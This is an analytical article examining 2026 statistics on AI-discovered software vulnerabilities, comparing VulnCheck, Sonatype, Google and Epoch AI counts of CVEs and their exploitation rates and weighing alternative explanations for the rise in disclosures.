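In November VulnCheck reported that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs on its Anthropic list, CVE-2026-26980 in Ghost and CVE-2026-61500. That is 0.45%, about a third of the usual rate, but the interval for two cases in 442 runs from 0.1% to 1.6%. The result therefore doesn't show that the flaws Anthropic finds are less likely than average to be exploited.

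These intervals allow only for chance. They assume that the listed flaws are a random sample of all AI-found flaws, which they are not.

### The 1.4% is not a rate for the same flaws

VulnCheck got the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the half-year by the number of CVEs published in that period. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to 34,903 CVEs, which gives the same percentage.

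But many of the 495 have older CVE numbers. For 148 of them, the first evidence of exploitation came more than a year after the CVE, and for 55 it came more than four years after. None of those 148 can be among the 34,903, which leaves at most 347 that could be, and some of those probably date from 2025 too. VulnCheck found about 200 CVEs from the half-year that attackers had exploited within 31 days of publication.

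| Group | Exploited | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-attributed flaws | 14 | 1,061 | 1.3% |
| All flaws newly listed as exploited | 495 | 34,903 | 1.4% |
| Without those first exploited after more than a year | 347 | 34,903 | 1.0% |
| Only those exploited within 31 days | about 200 | 34,903 | 0.6% |

The exploited share of CVEs published in the half-year was therefore between 0.6% and 1.0%. If most of the 1,061 AI-attributed flaws were also published then, their exploited share of 1.3% is above average rather than slightly below it. The interval still includes 1.0%, so the difference could be chance. VulnCheck doesn't give the publication dates, and CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) says only that Garrity identified the flaws during the half-year.

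The average is also falling. VulnCheck's ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, newly listed exploited flaws increased by 10% and CVEs by 45%. If AI is adding thousands of CVEs that nobody attacks, it is lowering the average that VulnCheck uses as its baseline.

The measured exploitation rate depends more on who keeps the list of exploited flaws than on any of this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses Google's own observations. According to Markovic, it found that attackers had exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, about a sixth of VulnCheck's 1.3%. VulnCheck checked both of its groups against the same list, so their rates can be compared with each other, but not with Google's.

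### Time, products and unlabelled finds

VulnCheck reports that the median time from a CVE's publication to its exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026. A CVE published after 11 April had been public for less than 80 days at the end of June. Many of the AI-attributed flaws were probably published after that date, because Project Glasswing started in April and, according to CyberScoop, Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak followed in May. The exploited share of these flaws will therefore probably rise. A fairer test would compare flaws of the same age, for example by counting only exploitation within 90 days of publication and waiting until every flaw had been public that long.

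Attackers also target some types of products more than others. A third of the 495 exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and almost 14% were in network edge devices, according to CyberScoop. By contrast, most of the CVEs credited to Anthropic on VulnCheck's April list were in Firefox and an encryption library.

An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose attackers exploit 3% of flaws in website plugins and 0.5% of flaws in code libraries, regardless of who found them. If plugins make up a tenth of the AI-found flaws and half of the others, attackers will exploit 0.75% of the AI-found flaws and 1.75% of the others. AI-found flaws will look less than half as dangerous, although who found a flaw makes no difference within either kind of product.

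Exploitation is also easier to notice in some products. Patchstack and Wordfence, two WordPress plugin security companies, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 flaws. Attacks on less closely watched software may never appear on VulnCheck's list.

In Google's study, half of the flaws identified as probably AI-found allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run code on somebody else's machine over a network. Google's researchers think the difference mostly reflects what people ask AI agents to examine, such as infrastructure and the code that guards sensitive privileges.

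Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group for higher ratings, so AI-found flaws were no more likely to be rated above medium. This is a weaker result than Markovic's title suggests, though the BeyondTrust flaw does fit the title. One group of attackers exploited that flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

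Unlabelled AI finds cause a different problem, because they end up in the comparison group. VulnCheck compares AI-attributed flaws with all CVEs, which include AI-found flaws that nobody credited to AI. If *a* is the exploitation rate for AI-found flaws, *h* is the rate for the rest, and *s* is the share of all CVEs that AI found, the measured difference is:

`a − (s × a + (1 − s) × h) = (1 − s) × (a − h)`

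Suppose the true rates are 2% for AI-found flaws and 1% for the rest. If AI found half of all CVEs, the overall average is 1.5%, and AI-found flaws look only a third more dangerous than average instead of twice as dangerous as the rest. If AI found 80%, the average is 1.8%, and they look only 11% more dangerous. As AI finds a larger share of flaws, comparing them with the overall average will show less difference, whatever the true rates are.

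The 1.3% could also be biased upward. Journalists and researchers write about exploited flaws and often explain how they were found, so an AI-found flaw may be more likely to be labeled as one if it has been exploited.

Garrity said the data doesn't suggest a higher risk, which is fair because it only reports a lack of evidence. CyberScoop's version, that AI-discovered flaws were no more or less likely to be exploited, is too strong a claim to base on 14 cases. VulnCheck has a better argument, which doesn't depend on knowing which flaws AI discovered. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025, even though many more CVEs were published. By mid-2026, VulnCheck had not seen the extra CVEs lead to more flaws being exploited that quickly.

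Google's figures are less reassuring. Google counted 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 141 from January to August 2026, a two-thirds rise in the monthly average. Its researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and disclosures. If so, AI could be making exploitation more common even if AI-found flaws are no more attractive to attackers than others.

### Sonatype's 60 to 65

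Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, gives a far smaller total of 60 to 65 public AI-discovered CVEs in *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026), using data up to 22 April. It counts a flaw as "confirmed" only if the maker's advisory, the CVE record or an authoritative disclosure post explicitly credits AI.

The range seems to reflect inconsistent counts. Sonatype's totals by discoverer add up to 62, its monthly figures add up to 65, and its list of evidence covers 60 CVEs. The list also describes three Firefox 150 CVEs as part of the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found, but Mozilla says they are separate.

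Sonatype credits AISLE with about 26 CVEs, although AISLE claimed more than 180 by April and now lists 231 on its website. Sonatype's rule doesn't clearly account for which ones it accepted. Sonatype's list includes the twelve OpenSSL flaws from January, but OpenSSL's notices name AISLE's employees and no AI system. Those flaws qualify only if AISLE's announcement counts as authoritative, and AISLE also says its AI found the flaws that Sonatype left out.

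Sonatype also missed flaws that fit its rule. Eleven of the 40 CVEs in VulnCheck's April list are not among Sonatype's 60: nine in wolfSSL, one in NGINX Plus and one in OpenSSL. Nine of the eleven have credits that name Claude, and all were public before Sonatype's cut-off date.

The table keeps the date at April 2026 and changes only what counts.

| What counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Sonatype's list without the twelve OpenSSL flaws | 48 |
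| Sonatype's list | 60 |
| Adding the eleven CVEs found only in VulnCheck's list | 71 |
| Adding the rest of AISLE's claimed CVEs | at least 227 |
| Adding each of Mozilla's 271 bugs as a separate flaw | at least 498 |

The totals differ by a factor of ten, although the flaws and the date are the same. VulnCheck's 1,061 is comparable with the second-to-last row but not with the last, which counts bugs instead of CVE numbers.

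Some of the increase from 60 in April to 1,061 in July must be real growth. Garrity's Anthropic list is the best available guide to how much, because one person kept it throughout. It grew about 3.2 times, from 40 CVEs to 126. At that rate, Sonatype's 60 would have become about 190 by July, leaving about 870 flaws unexplained. Starting from the broader total of 227 instead gives about 715, which reduces the unexplained number by 60%.

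This estimate is rough. Garrity added sources after April, including Anthropic's ledger, so some of the growth in his count comes from looking in more places. Other finders may have grown faster than Anthropic. Berkeley's count might also include flaws from 2025, when Google's Big Sleep was already finding them, whereas Sonatype's list starts in January 2026. Even so, the rules probably account for at least as much of the gap as growth does, so the two totals don't form a single trend.

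Sonatype plotted its total of public AI-discovered CVEs and extended the line, projecting more than 3,500 by 5 September, when it expected the last disclosure deadlines for Anthropic's launch-day findings to pass. It wrote that if the total didn't rise about fifty-fold, Anthropic's claim of thousands of flaws was inflated.

VulnCheck's Anthropic list had only 442 entries by November. But Sonatype assumed in its test that Anthropic had reported all its findings to maintainers by 7 April and that each would get its own CVE number with an AI credit. Anthropic's ledger shows that most of its findings had still not reached a maintainer months later, and the deadline for a finding starts only when a maintainer receives it. The missing CVEs are therefore poor evidence that the flaws don't exist.

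### How Epoch counts

Epoch avoids these problems by ignoring who found each flaw. It downloads every CVE record published since 2020 and keeps those from 21 organisations it considers notable. Seventeen are large vendors, such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, and four are Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL. To qualify, an organisation must have published at least 50 CVEs since 2020 and either make widely used software or hardware or run a major open-source project. Epoch chose this group to exclude noisy submissions from less reputable sources.

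It then counts the CVEs with a high or critical severity score. The 21 organisations published about 1,550 of these in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, the latest month in Epoch's analysis of the group. Before the Mythos Preview announcement on 7 April, the monthly record was about 490. June's count was 3.2 times that record, and July's was 5.1 times.

The first version of Epoch AI's analysis put June's count at more than 3.5 times the previous record, then about 440. CNAs and others add and change severity scores after CVEs are published. These revisions raised the totals for 2025, so the multiple fell even though June's count had not changed. Further revisions could also change the totals for recent months.

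The increase would look larger if the baseline were an average month instead of a record one. Epoch points out that people were using Mythos Preview before the announcement, which may have raised the number of reports in March 2026. The record dates from 2025, so it mostly avoids this problem.

The 21 organisations are not typical of all CNAs. Epoch also publishes monthly totals for every CNA, most recently on 5 December. The shares in the table leave out CVEs without a severity score.

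| Month | Severe CVEs, 21 organisations | Severe CVEs, all CNAs | Severe share, all CNAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record before 7 April 2026 | about 490 | 2,926 (March 2026) | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | about 1,550 | 4,125 | 54.7% |
| July 2026 | about 2,500 | 5,421 | 57.9% |
| August 2026 | – | 7,045 | 60.9% |
| September 2026 | – | 7,748 | 57.1% |
| October 2026 | – | 8,492 | 52.6% |
| November 2026 | – | 7,995 | 50.8% |

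The "three times the record" figure for June applies to only 21 organisations and needs that qualification when quoted. Across all CNAs, June's total was only 1.4 times the old record, and the total didn't reach 2.9 times until October.

The difference may be a clue to the cause. At least eight of the 21 are connected with Glasswing's launch partners, and Mozilla and Apache also took part, so nearly half the group had early access to Mythos Preview. If the model caused the rise, it should be steeper in this group. But these are also some of the world's most closely studied software makers, so extra attention from researchers would have affected them first too.

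### Other reasons for the rise

A CNA can publish more CVEs because it changes which bugs it assigns them to. Linux became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes. The monthly total for all CNAs rose from 2,779 that February to 4,991 in May. Epoch tracks the same 21 organisations throughout, so new CNAs can't inflate its count, but changes in practice within the group still could.

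Chrome is a possible example. In May, Garrity found that its CVE count had grown 563% for the year to date, the largest increase among the suppliers he examined. He suspected AI was the cause but had no confirmation of which tools Google had used. The increase would look the same if Google had started assigning CVE numbers to more of the bugs its own staff find.

GitHub's CVEs grew by 476% over the same period. Epoch's group includes only the flaws in GitHub's own products, so this increase can't explain Epoch's result. Madison Oliver Ficorilli of GitHub told Garrity that no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%, and concluded that the cause was not one person or one tool. The figures support her conclusion about one person, but they don't rule out one tool, because thousands of reporters could all be using the same model.

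Epoch acknowledges that greater interest in finding bugs may also have caused part of the increase. This effect is hard to separate from that of AI, because news about Mythos Preview probably prompted people to re-examine old code, with and without AI models. Some of them would have found flaws that ordinary tools could have found years earlier.

Large releases can make individual months misleading because Epoch counts flaws by publication date, not discovery date. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month. CyberScoop reported 206 flaws in Microsoft's June release and 622 in July's. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026* (Marinho, 2026) counted 418 in August, and Veracode's *CISO Risk Intel Brief* (2026) put September's total at about 974.

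Microsoft's July release had 416 more flaws than its June release. Epoch's count for the 21 organisations rose by about 950 over the same period, so Microsoft's increase could explain at most 44% of the rise, and less if some of the flaws were not severe. Grouping can move flaws from one month to another, but it can't keep the total high for half a year. All CNAs together published an average of 2,289 severe CVEs a month from January to March 2026, and 8,078 a month from September to November.

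Severity scores could also exaggerate the increase. If the CNA hasn't scored a flaw, Epoch uses a score from another organisation that has added data to the record, so a minor flaw can be counted as severe. For example, if OpenSSL's part of the record for CVE-2026-28386 has no numerical score, Epoch's method uses CISA's 9.1 and counts the flaw as critical, although OpenSSL rated it low.

The figures for all CNAs give a rough limit on this effect. The share of scored CVEs rated high or critical rose from 43.7% in 2025 to 54.7% in June 2026. If it had stayed at the 2025 level, June would have had about 3,300 severe CVEs instead of 4,125. The higher share explains about a third of the increase over the monthly average for 2025, and the larger number of CVEs explains the rest. Even that third may not be an error, because the flaws AI finds could be more serious, as Google's comparison suggests.

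Comparisons with much earlier years are less reliable. In January 2021, 51% of CVEs had no score that Epoch could use, compared with 3.5% in June 2026. An unscored CVE can't be counted as severe, so the early totals are too low.

On 15 April, eight days after the Mythos Preview announcement, NIST decided to stop adding scores to most new CVEs. The change would distort a count based on the NVD's scores, but Epoch takes its data from the CVE Program.

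### Did AI find most of the year's CVEs?

The increase goes well beyond severe flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026) reported in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) compares VulnCheck's count of 100,222 that afternoon with the tracking site CVE.ICU's count of 97,664 the next morning. Epoch's monthly figures add up to 109,348 by 5 December.

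Sources disagree more about how fast disclosures increased. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's totals slightly more than doubled, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August. Epoch's totals almost tripled, from 4,275 to 12,252.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to AI, according to KIberblick. VulnCheck could link only about 0.5% of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, so his estimate is right only if many other people are using AI and the records mostly don't show it.

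Epoch counted 106,057 CVEs published by CNAs from January to November 2026, up from 42,369 in the same months of 2025. If everything except AI had stayed constant, AI would explain the whole increase of 63,688, which is 60% of the 2026 total. AI would have to account for about five sixths of the increase for the estimate that it found most of the year's CVEs to be right.

But CVE numbers were already growing by about 20% a year. If that growth had continued without AI, the unexplained part would shrink to about 55,000, and AI would have to account for 96% of it. Bressers may instead have meant most of the increase, which is much easier to believe. These calculations also assume that AI found almost nothing in 2025 and that people who adopted AI did not stop using other methods to find flaws.

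### What would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different, so better data could distinguish them.

| Possible cause | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Access to stronger AI models | Organisations with early access against similar ones without it |
| More people searching | Valid reports for each hour of work, with and without AI |
| Changed CNA practice | CVEs against the number of security fixes in the code |
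| Grouped releases | Dates of reports to the maker, or totals over several months |
| Severity scoring | One team rescoring old and new flaws without seeing their dates |

Comparing organisations with and without early access is the most practical test, because Epoch already publishes its data by organisation. If severe CVE counts rose sharply for Glasswing's partners in the spring, and for similar companies only after they got comparable models, AI would be the most likely cause. General interest in bug-hunting would explain that timing much less well. However, some of the other organisations may have had unannounced access, and OpenAI launched its own programme for trusted partners on 7 May, so a clean comparison can cover only about a month.

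The software makers could answer the question more directly from their own records, as Mozilla did with the breakdown of its April fixes. GitHub could publish the monthly share of accepted reports whose senders ticked its box for AI assistance, without naming anyone. That share would overestimate AI discovery, because the box also covers help with writing, but a sudden change in it would still be informative.
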